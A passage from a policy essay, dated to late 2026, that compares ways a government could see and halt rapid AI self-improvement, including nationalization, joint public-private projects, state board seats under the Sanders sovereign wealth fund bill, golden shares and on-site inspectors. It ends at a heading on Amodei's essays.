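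A president would almost certainly need Congress's approval to take over an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

At the time, Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Truman's government admitted that it had not met the conditions. Congress let Title II lapse the next year, as Ackerman recounted in an earlier essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars, 2025). A president who seized an AI company today would therefore have even less legal support than Truman had.

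The rest of the Defense Production Act does not transfer ownership. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the Act's broader powers, such as making a company accept new contracts, are largely untested, and that presidents have barely used the power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. It is unclear whether the government can make a company supply a product it does not already offer. The Act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force in February 2026 ran only to September.

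Ackerman accepted that outright nationalization under the Act might be impossible. He suggested restoring Title II, or waiting until the companies needed a bailout and then setting terms close to confiscation. A threat might also work without the government winning in court. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth needed only to worry Anthropic enough to change its behaviour.

A secure takeover needs a new law, so its supporters have to explain why Congress shouldn't instead pass a far cheaper one that lets a regulator halt training and internal use. Their best answer is that an owner also controls hiring, budgets and research priorities, and can change them without defending each order in court.

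### What it would cost

The table gives recent valuations of three frontier AI companies. Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026) gives the market values of Anthropic and Alphabet on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figure is the latest valuation it was seeking from private investors, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported in December. Porcaro describes the voting arrangements.

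| Company | Valuation | Where the voting power lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.8 trillion | Two special shares with no claim on profits |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | A nonprofit that owns 26% of the stock and appoints the whole board |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $3.3 trillion | Founders and other leaders hold shares with ten votes each |

Buying all three would cost about $6.4 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would add $1.9 trillion. Anthropic alone would cost nine times as much as the federal government's research portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. The government could perhaps save money by buying only Google's AI division rather than the whole company, but the division has no market price.

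The government would get valuable companies in return, but their prices depend on investors' hopes for future growth. A long halt to development would destroy much of that value, so the purchase would be worth less the more likely the government was to use its power to stop.

Porcaro suggests a cheaper option, in which the government takes only Anthropic's two special shares. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives a company belonging to the founders 50.1% of the votes. Together they would give the government control of Anthropic, which buying 51% of the ordinary shares would not. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner loses, and these two shares have no claim on the company's profits, so Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay something, but perhaps far less than the whole company is worth.

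Ordinary shareholders would probably sue. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and may put its mission ahead of profit. Anthropic has also warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. But the idea is new, and a court might reject it.

Taking over an AI company could cost the government more if it then used its power to stop development. Porcaro notes that minority shareholders would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running. Delaying one training run would probably not count as a shutdown, but indefinitely halting all new models might come close.

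### Staff, speed and foreign competitors

After paying so much, the government might lose the people who make the companies valuable. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Ufberg that a government buyer would probably damage what it was trying to control. Schneier and Sanders are willing to let people leave. They would bring salaries into line with the civil service, and anyone dissatisfied could look for a private company that still paid more.

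Losing researchers to competitors might be acceptable for a public service, but it would be dangerous for a safety project. The researchers would take their knowledge with them, and the riskiest work might continue where the government could not stop it. The project would also lose the people best able to recognise signs of acceleration.

A government worried about safety could keep paying market salaries, which would add little to a total cost in the trillions. It could also take over all the American companies at once, so that staff had fewer places to go. But Aschenbrenner's project would involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and some people would refuse to work that way at any salary. Many foreign researchers might not get security clearance.

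People who want AI to slow down lose little if government ownership slows development, but slow decisions are a bigger problem for their case. Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb gives an example. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee on uranium, but little happened at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. For months in 1941, the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Officials had the evidence and the authority to act on it, but they still lost a year or more.

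Aschenbrenner replied that governments can move very fast once a threat is obvious. In March 2020, American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. But people could see hospitals filling up, while the signs of recursive self-improvement might be a few charts of research productivity, which officials could easily dismiss or misunderstand.

The US government also cannot nationalize companies in China. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind the leading American ones. If that is right, American companies would lose their lead within months if only they stopped. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to win the race and then stop other countries from building dangerous systems. Jennings also wanted America to stay ahead. Both wanted the state to take charge of AI development, but neither proposed stopping it altogether.

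A takeover might also make China less willing to slow down. The Cairo Review warns that each country tends to see the other's growing control over AI companies as preparation for military use. It argues that Beijing has little need to seize its own companies, because it can already steer them through regulation, state purchasing and access to computing. Formally taking them over could drive away their best researchers.

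Supporters of nationalization could answer that a government in full control of its own companies could more credibly promise to slow down. MIRI's article makes a similar argument for domestic regulation, which it says would strengthen America's position in international negotiations. Ownership would make it easier for the United States to order its companies to stop. To make its promise believable, however, it would still have to show other countries that the companies had stopped, and foreign governments would want their own way of checking.

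## The case for a joint public-private project

In a joint project, the government would help to run AI development without buying the companies. Supporters hope this would give the state the power to order a stop while keeping the engineers and managers whom a takeover might drive away. The designs range from placing conditions on government contracts to creating an international organisation with its own computing centres. They differ in who would see the evidence of acceleration, who could order a stop and who could overrule that order.

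### Soft nationalization

In 2024 two AI policy researchers, Cheng and Katzke, predicted that the US government would gradually gain control of AI companies as its worries about national security grew, a process they called soft nationalization. Officials could demand security clearances for researchers, place permanent liaisons inside companies, restrict whom they sell to, require approval for large training runs or buy minority stakes. Cheng and Katzke expected full ownership only as a last resort, because it would be hard to carry out and the government could get most of what it wanted without it. They later accepted that the term "soft nationalization" did not suit many of the milder measures, such as monitoring.

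Events have largely followed this forecast, and have moved faster than in its examples. In one hypothetical scenario, the government tightens export controls on AI research after an alarming Chinese breakthrough in late 2029, but the Commerce Department had already put export controls on two finished Anthropic models in June 2026. By July, the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The government also owns stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control rather than rescues.

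Cheng and Katzke have also been right so far that the government would avoid slowing AI development without an agreement that included China. The 2026 controls limit who may use a finished model, and none is known to have halted a training run.

Under this system, officials see only what companies choose to show them or disclose under threat. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department can block a release within a day, and a company can fight the decision only by lobbying the administration or going to court.

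The rules are also partly secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the new arrangements a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Officials can act quickly under such a system, but neither a company contesting an order nor a legislator who thinks officials should have issued one has a published rule to cite.

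### Laboratories that contractors run

The United States already combines public ownership with outside management for some of its most dangerous research. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, the contractor is a partnership between two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle. The contractor employs the scientists, while the government sets the goals, pays the costs plus a fee and keeps its own officials on site. The department can replace a lab's managers and keep most of its staff, who go to work for the new contractor.

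Officials would have a right to the records of an AI laboratory of this kind, but would still depend on the contractor to notice and explain signs of acceleration. The Energy Department's contracts let the official in charge of them stop work that causes serious harm or imminent danger. The contractor cannot overrule that order, but the official's superiors can.

These laboratories do sometimes stop work. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, who worked for the contractor that ran the lab, halted almost all work after a laser injured an intern's eye and two disks of classified data seemed to be missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Some of the work did not resume for months, and estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

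A contractor will therefore stop work at a public laboratory, even at great expense, at least after an accident or a security lapse, which the rules already treat as failures. But rapid progress is the purpose of a research laboratory, so an AI laboratory would need a written rule that treats some kinds of progress as a danger.

The government built the nuclear laboratories itself, but AI companies already have the researchers and computers. If the government built its own AI laboratory while those companies continued their research separately, it could see and stop only the work in its own laboratory.

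### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched what sounds like a joint project in November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary runs a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

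AI companies take part in the Genesis Mission as partners and suppliers. In October, 11 technology companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $200 million from OpenAI, Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The order tells the energy secretary to draw up agreements on sharing models and protecting trade secrets, but it gives the secretary no power over the models that companies build for themselves. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform, its users and its scientific results, but the order does not list evidence that AI is speeding up AI research among the required contents. The secretary can stop work on the platform, and the president can overrule the secretary, but the order gives neither of them a new way to stop a training run at OpenAI.

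Genesis therefore belongs at the mildest end of soft nationalization, where Cheng and Katzke put joint research programmes. Some of its work happens in contractor-run laboratories, but the companies still own their frontier models and are free to train new ones. The order also calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so Genesis's managers would be going against their instructions if they slowed AI down. The government could require companies to share evidence of AI acceleration as a condition of taking part, but companies contributing tools and computing might leave.

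### A single project for training

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively opposed a single project because it would concentrate power. The paper and its online discussion also describe a less powerful version of the project. One organisation would do all the pre-training of larger models, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. It would also check whether the models could cause a catastrophe and could build AI agents to help with its own research, but it could do nothing else. More than five private companies would adapt the models, turn them into products and sell access to them.

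The project's staff would see AI accelerating first-hand, because its own agents would be doing AI research. If the project stopped, no Western competitor could lawfully overtake it by pre-training a larger model. It would also have no sales to lose, which removes one motive for carrying on. Public funding would be safer than charging companies a fee for each new model, because the fee would make the project depend on their sales. The proposal leaves open who would own the project, who could order its managers to stop and who could overrule that order.

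The joint project's biggest weakness is that it controls only pre-training. If private companies could do as much reinforcement learning as they liked afterwards, they could keep making a model better at AI research after the central project had stopped. A workable version would have to limit later training too.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a broader limit. Member countries would need approval from a new international organisation to train a model using more than 10^27 operations. They would also have to accept inspections to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the most advanced work.

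That threshold looks far too high today. It is ten times the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the bill's threshold. The organisation could lower its threshold, but until it did, a company could build similar models without asking permission.

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. COMSAT, a private American company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so at least some European governments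 had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, another 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions.

The AI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Together, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

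The allies' influence could be weaker than this suggests. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares, up to 23% of the total, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23% and the organisation calculated majorities from countries' shares alone, the US share of the vote would rise to 68%, more than two-thirds. The rule about six founders would then be the allies' only check, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves it out.

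Forethought does not list pausing a training run among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably order or refuse a pause by itself. Members with two-thirds of the votes could set conditions for stopping in advance, because adopting the organisation's safety policy would require that majority. The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the computing centres, half of which would be in the United States. An ally that saw evidence of dangerous acceleration might therefore be able to stop the machines even after losing a vote. But the proposal does not specify what the contractor must tell member governments, so the allies might not know when to use the switches.

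Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept such switches. Alternatively, each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Destroying them would slow the project but leave the other chips running. The author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because they now think a runaway acceleration is less likely and partly because companies may solve the main safety problems for commercial reasons.

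Intelsat is good evidence that governments can share control of an important technology while private companies build it. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, five years after the agreement. But its members all wanted satellites and made most decisions unanimously, so its history does not show whether allies could make a dominant partner stop.

Even the fast negotiations that created Intelsat took two years. If AI's efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured in 2026, it would grow 256-fold in that time, though the quality of the final results would only roughly triple. Governments would therefore need to have a treaty ready before the evidence became alarming.

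### Private skill and a public stop

The same people may work less well in a joint project. In the discussion of Forethought's paper on a single Western project, one participant argued that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and how to debug a training run. Competing companies make these decisions differently, and a single project would probably be run less well than the best of them. Another participant said progress in fusion research had become very slow after funding concentrated on one type of reactor, though a third blamed the materials and electronics of the time.

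One of the paper's authors tentatively agreed that merging the companies might slow American AI. People who want more time may welcome a slowdown, but bad management could damage the safety work as well.

The discussion produced better arguments about stopping. One participant compared building a powerful AI system to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters. If five projects each carried an independent 5% risk, the combined risk would be 23%. The participant thought that any regulation strict enough to prevent this would amount to centralization. An author answered that approving other people's training runs is very different from having sole control of the technology. Someone else said that a government would have fewer people to persuade if there were only one project, but that it could also pause several companies if it already regulated them heavily.

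A regulator could have the same power to stop the work, which weakens the main argument for a joint project, as it does the case for nationalization. A joint project would mainly add daily contact with the work. Officials who shared computers and offices with the engineers might hear about an acceleration sooner. The project could also take time to investigate a worrying result, whereas a private company would fear losing ground to competitors. Both benefits depend on the project including all frontier work, and Genesis does not include all of it.

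### Blurred responsibility

When officials and managers share control, each group can assume that the other will act, and blame the other afterwards. The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in got lost even within a single company. A joint project would have two sets of managers, with different employers and reasons to keep quiet.

Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, had this problem. FBI agents raided it in 1989 over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor, argued that it could not do the work the government required without breaking hazardous waste laws. The company pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individual at Rockwell or the Energy Department.

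Supporters of a joint project could reply that clear rules would solve much of this. Energy Department rules already let workers at its sites stop work when they discover a serious danger. A joint AI project could likewise let several people order a stop, including the company's safety staff and the officials on site, but let only one named official restart the work. Nobody could then claim that stopping was someone else's job, and everyone would know who had decided to carry on. The project would have to accept some false alarms, like the one over the disks at Los Alamos. The official who could restart the work would also face heavy pressure from everyone waiting.

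### A protected position for the companies

A company inside a joint project could gain public money and protection from competitors. The US government created Intelsat partly to stop AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, from monopolising satellite communications. But communications carriers received half the shares in COMSAT, Intelsat's US member. Intelsat's early rules excluded regional rivals, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Competition later forced it to cut its prices.

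One Forethought author, discussing a single Western project, worried that an AI monopoly might sell weaker models at high prices and keep the best for itself to extend its lead. Outsiders would then have even less evidence of how fast AI was improving. The government would also find it hard to punish or replace the only company that could do the work.

Researchers at Forethought suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. These sales would limit the project's lead but also spread capabilities that a government might later want to contain. Banning the project from selling products, as in the plan for a single training organisation, would avoid some of these problems. Federal rules already bar contractor-run laboratories from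 using their privileged access to compete with private companies.

The government could also regularly put the contract out to tender, as COMSAT did when it hired companies to develop Intelsat's technology. A tender works only if at least two companies can do the job. A joint project that absorbed every frontier company would end that competition, so the government would need to keep several of them in business, even if it let only one at a time do the largest training runs.

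## The case for binding state seats on company boards

A government could also leave AI companies private and competing, and put its own people on their boards. A company director already has a legal right to see the company's records and a vote on what it does. State directors would therefore seem to have both access to evidence that AI is accelerating and the power to stop it, without the government having to buy the companies or run their laboratories. How well this works depends on what information reaches the board and what happens when directors disagree.

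### What a director sees and what a board decides

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Delaware law lets every director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a much broader right than ordinary shareholders have. A state-appointed director who suspected that AI was accelerating could ask for internal test results, staff surveys and logs of computing use. Delaware courts have generally let an investor see what its representative on the board sees, so the director could probably brief the government.

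Directors mostly read what managers send them before meetings, but the law expects them to keep informed about the gravest risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for hearing about food safety. A court might also allow a suit against an AI company's directors who never asked about losing control of a model. But this duty requires directors to get information, and it doesn't require the board to vote on each risky activity.

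Boards usually vote on matters such as hiring the chief executive, annual budgets, issuing new shares, mergers and the largest contracts, and leave most other decisions to managers. A board might approve billions of dollars for computing without deciding which models the company will train with it. Researchers start, change and abandon training runs far more often than directors meet. The internal use of a new model is even less likely to come to a vote, because staff can start working with it without a customer, contract or announcement.

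Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer decided whether training and deployment could continue when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead, so a state director would have seen the evidence but had no vote. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT was released, later said that the board had learned about the release from Twitter. OpenAI has since said that a board committee can delay a release, but this still leaves decisions about training and internal use to managers.

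### What each kind of seat can block

A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. The table assumes that the board has ten directors, all are present, and only the state directors want to stop a training run.

| The state's position | If the run needs the board's approval | If managers can start the run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| One director | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
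| Five directors | Can stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Six directors | Can stop it | Can stop it |
| A golden share with a veto over training runs | Can stop it | Can stop it |

If the state held five of ten board seats, a tied vote would stop a training run only if managers needed the board's approval to proceed. Without that requirement, the state directors would need a sixth vote to stop the run. A rule requiring approval for large runs would help the state more than one or two extra seats that still left it without a majority. The state would need to get the rule from Congress or as a condition of taking its seats, because a tied board could not adopt it later.

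A golden share can provide such a veto without any board seats. But a veto over starting a training run does not let the holder halt one already under way, unless the share also requires managers to get consent to continue past set points. Only a board majority can order safety research or dismiss an executive who hides bad results.

A single state director can still ask awkward questions, put acceleration on the agenda and warn the other directors. That could help if the others are uneasy but poorly informed, though it is a weak safeguard if they understand the danger and want to continue anyway.

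### How the Sanders bill would work

The most ambitious proposal for state directors is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. Sanders wants to share the wealth from AI, but he also wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

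The companies would pay a tax in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create 100 more and give them to the fund, which would then own half of the 200. If the company was worth $200, each original share would fall from $2 to about $1. Existing shareholders would lose half their wealth in the company, and the government would pay nothing.

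That makes the plan far cheaper for the government than buying the companies, but easier to attack in court. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* describes the tax as confiscation and argues that the Constitution requires compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law.

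The fund's share could rise above half. If the fund and private owners each began with 100 shares and the company issued 10 new shares to its staff, it would have to give the fund another 10. If it then bought back 10 shares from private owners, the fund would hold 110 of 210 shares, a majority. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%, or 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

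The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, computing centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Google and other companies with many businesses would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. The sales threshold leaves a gap that matters for recursive self-improvement, because a company could run on investors' money, use its best models only for its own research and owe the fund nothing.

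Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One would need experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although that protection may be weaker than it looks.

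The commission would choose state directors and use its votes to elect as many as possible to each board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests. The bill does not rank these goals, so a director who thought that a training run was dangerous but that halting it would bankrupt the company would have to decide whether safety or solvency mattered more.

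Shareholders could not sue the state directors for pursuing the five goals, or challenge a decision by the whole board to pursue them. This is one of the bill's more useful ideas. A director of an ordinary company who votes to halt profitable work has reason to worry about a lawsuit, even though courts usually defer to directors' judgement. Under the bill, private directors could join the state directors in stopping a run without worrying about being sued.

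### Whether half the votes could stop a training run

The bill has no clause about training runs, no special veto for the fund and no rule for breaking a tie. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's first outline promised equal board seats, but the bill gives the fund only as many seats as its shares entitle it to elect, which could be none, half or all of the board, depending on the company.

In a company with many small shareholders, half the votes would usually be enough for control. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. Suppose the fund votes its 100 shares and private investors vote only 90 of theirs. If each side backs its own candidates, the fund wins every seat up for election. State directors could then order a halt and replace a chief executive who ignored them. If only some seats were up for election each year, the fund would need longer to win control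 of the board.

Anthropic is different because a trust holds a special share that elects most of the board. The bill requires companies to issue the fund matching shares of every class, so Anthropic would presumably have to give it a second special share. The trust and the fund would then have equal power to fill those seats. If they disagreed, the existing directors would normally stay in office, and managers could keep training models. A court could eventually appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. At OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the whole board, the fund's power would depend on whether the right to appoint directors comes with a class of shares or belongs to the nonprofit itself.

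The fund could block some decisions anywhere. Mergers and changes to a Delaware company's charter generally need a majority of all the votes, which the other shareholders could not reach without the fund. The fund could not change the charter alone either, because its 100 of the 200 votes would be one short of a majority and the board would have to propose the change first. The state could therefore reliably block a sale of the company, but its power to stop the company from training its next model would be much less certain.

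Congress could fix this by requiring each company to get the state directors' consent before starting or continuing a large training run, and before using a new model for AI research. The state would then not need half the votes. A single seat with a special veto, or a golden share, would be enough, and Congress could create either without taking half of a company. A large holding would still help the state elect directors and replace managers, but the state would rely mainly on the veto to stop AI development.

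### The $1,000 payment

The fund would aim to pay out 5% of its average market value each year, less its running costs. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The Washington Examiner valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion, which would produce about $370 per person, though the bill covers more than seven companies.

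It is unclear where the money would come from. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders said the payments would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May and that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion this year. Chipmakers are more profitable, but $700 billion would still be very hard to reach.

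The bill prohibits only payments that would require the fund to sell shares, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares. If the commission sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in a company would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years, leaving the public with less power to stop the company's AI development.

The payment would give people a reason to oppose a stop, and a longer stop would give them a stronger one. The fund would average its value over the months of the year. If a pause cut share prices by 40% for three months and they then fully recovered, that year's payment would fall by 10%, or about $100. If prices stayed 40% lower, each person would lose about $410 a year. Sanders's office says companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would have invested nothing, but they would still notice a smaller cheque.

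Alaska, one of Sanders's models, shows how attached voters can become to such payments. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend from the state's oil fund to help close a budget gap. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments. Alaska's fund also invests around the world, so its income doesn't depend mainly on the oil companies that the state regulates, whereas the AI fund would hold shares in the companies that its directors might have to stop.

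A payment of a few hundred dollars would probably not make people accept a danger they understood. But evidence of acceleration is likely to be technical and disputed, while the lost money would be easy to see. Paying the money from general taxes, or letting the fund diversify its investments, would make the payment depend less on AI companies, though diversifying would also mean giving up some of the fund's votes.

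### Smaller stakes and golden shares

President Trump has talked about much smaller holdings. In early June he told reporters that a government stake would make the American public a partner in the AI companies and that people were "gonna like it better" if they benefited. Stakes of 1% to 5% were under discussion, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April to give every citizen a share in AI's growth. By July it was discussing a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion according to Tom's Hardware, and the plan was for other leading companies to give the same stake.

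A stake that small gives its owner almost no control, but the owner can still gain a lot from growth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it considered limiting the release of an OpenAI model. A small holding without special rights would therefore make the state more biased, but no better informed or more able to stop AI development.

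The government's investment in Intel, the chipmaker, is close to this model. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The shares had risen nearly fivefold by July 2026, so the deal looks like a good investment so far, but it gives officials no new way to supervise the company.

The US Steel golden share gives the government substantial control but no share of the profits. The Trump administration obtained it in 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy US Steel. It lets the president appoint one director and veto specific decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. When US Steel planned that September to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, the administration threatened to use the share, and the company dropped the plan.

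That episode shows that a government can use a golden share to change a company's decision within weeks. But the government used it to keep a plant running, and the share's terms protect investment and production. A golden share in an AI company would need to give the government vetoes over training and internal use, and a right to see the company's evidence.

China's special management shares usually combine a tiny stake with a board seat. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained one of its three board seats. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps, and the seat reportedly came with powers over their content. These rights give the Chinese state more control than the US government gets from its 9.9% stake in Intel. But the main purpose seems to be controlling what the public sees, and one director in three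 can't win an ordinary vote alone. The Chinese government can also punish the company through its regulators, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence comes from the stake.

### Competition and favouritism

The American Action Forum objects that a government with directors at every AI company could coordinate the whole industry. US antitrust law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The Forum argues that different state directors with identical goals would create the same danger. Antitrust officials have taken a similar view of private investors who send different representatives to rival boards.

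Sanders's bill would ban the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate competitors' behavior. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. It also calls common ownership generally illegal, which goes too far. Large index funds already own shares in many competing companies, although they do not usually fill the board seats.

The ban may be worse for safety than the coordination, because the most useful thing a common owner could do is stop all the companies together. A judge might well treat the pace of training as competitive behaviour and find that a joint pause broke the ban. The commission could then be sure of staying within the law only by acting against one company at a time. Congress could allow joint pauses on safety grounds while still forbidding the fund to coordinate prices or divide up customers.

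The Forum's other main worry is favouritism. Businesses might choose an AI supplier for its relationship with the White House rather than its product, and AI companies might use their state directors to win contracts or keep out new competitors. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that because the government buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them, it can't be a neutral regulator if it also owns part of them.

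One reply is that a fund holding half of every large AI company has little reason to favor one over another. This argument fits Sanders's plan better than OpenAI's, because the government might own part of OpenAI alone if other companies refused to join. Even under the Sanders bill, the fund could gain by protecting its companies from smaller firms below the sales threshold. The bill would require the fund to publish its votes every quarter, which would expose some abuses, but not private conversations with managers.

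Supporters can also point out that officials already have ways to favour or punish AI companies without owning them, including contracts and export controls. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Wilkins and Tucker argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Public votes and fixed duties could be better than private deals. But a board seat would add to the government's existing powers, and the Forum warns that private directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. A single state director could then have far more influence than one vote would normally carry, whether the government wanted the company to stop or to go faster.

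### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the American proposals had become law by early December. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, had shown no sign of reaching a vote. It will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. A new version would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

Trump's idea has never become a detailed plan. Semafor reported in June that his Treasury secretary wanted to put any AI shares into investment accounts for children, while his commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. OpenAI's 5% offer was still at a very early stage that month, and no other company had agreed to join. Axios wrote that the offer would probably need an act of Congress.

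The idea of government stakes in private companies may outlast this administration. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals as they look ahead to the 2028 election. Shares that one government acquires to make money could later help another gain board seats, provided the shares carry votes.

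## The case for keeping the state outside and giving it inspectors and a veto

Supporters of arm's-length oversight argue that a government can see AI accelerating and stop it without owning or co-governing the companies that build it. They want inspectors to pass evidence quickly to an outside authority with the legal power to act on it.

The United States already supervises nuclear power plants this way. Private companies own most of the plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site. On 24 March 1987 the commission heard that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. Seven days later it ordered the plant shut down, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. Over seven days, at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, AI models would become only about 5% more efficient at choosing experiments.

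A government can therefore stop dangerous work quickly without owning it. But the commission had inspectors at the plant and still learned from a tip that operators were sleeping. A jump in research productivity could also be harder to recognize as a hazard than a sleeping operator, because it could look like good news.

### Amodei's three essays

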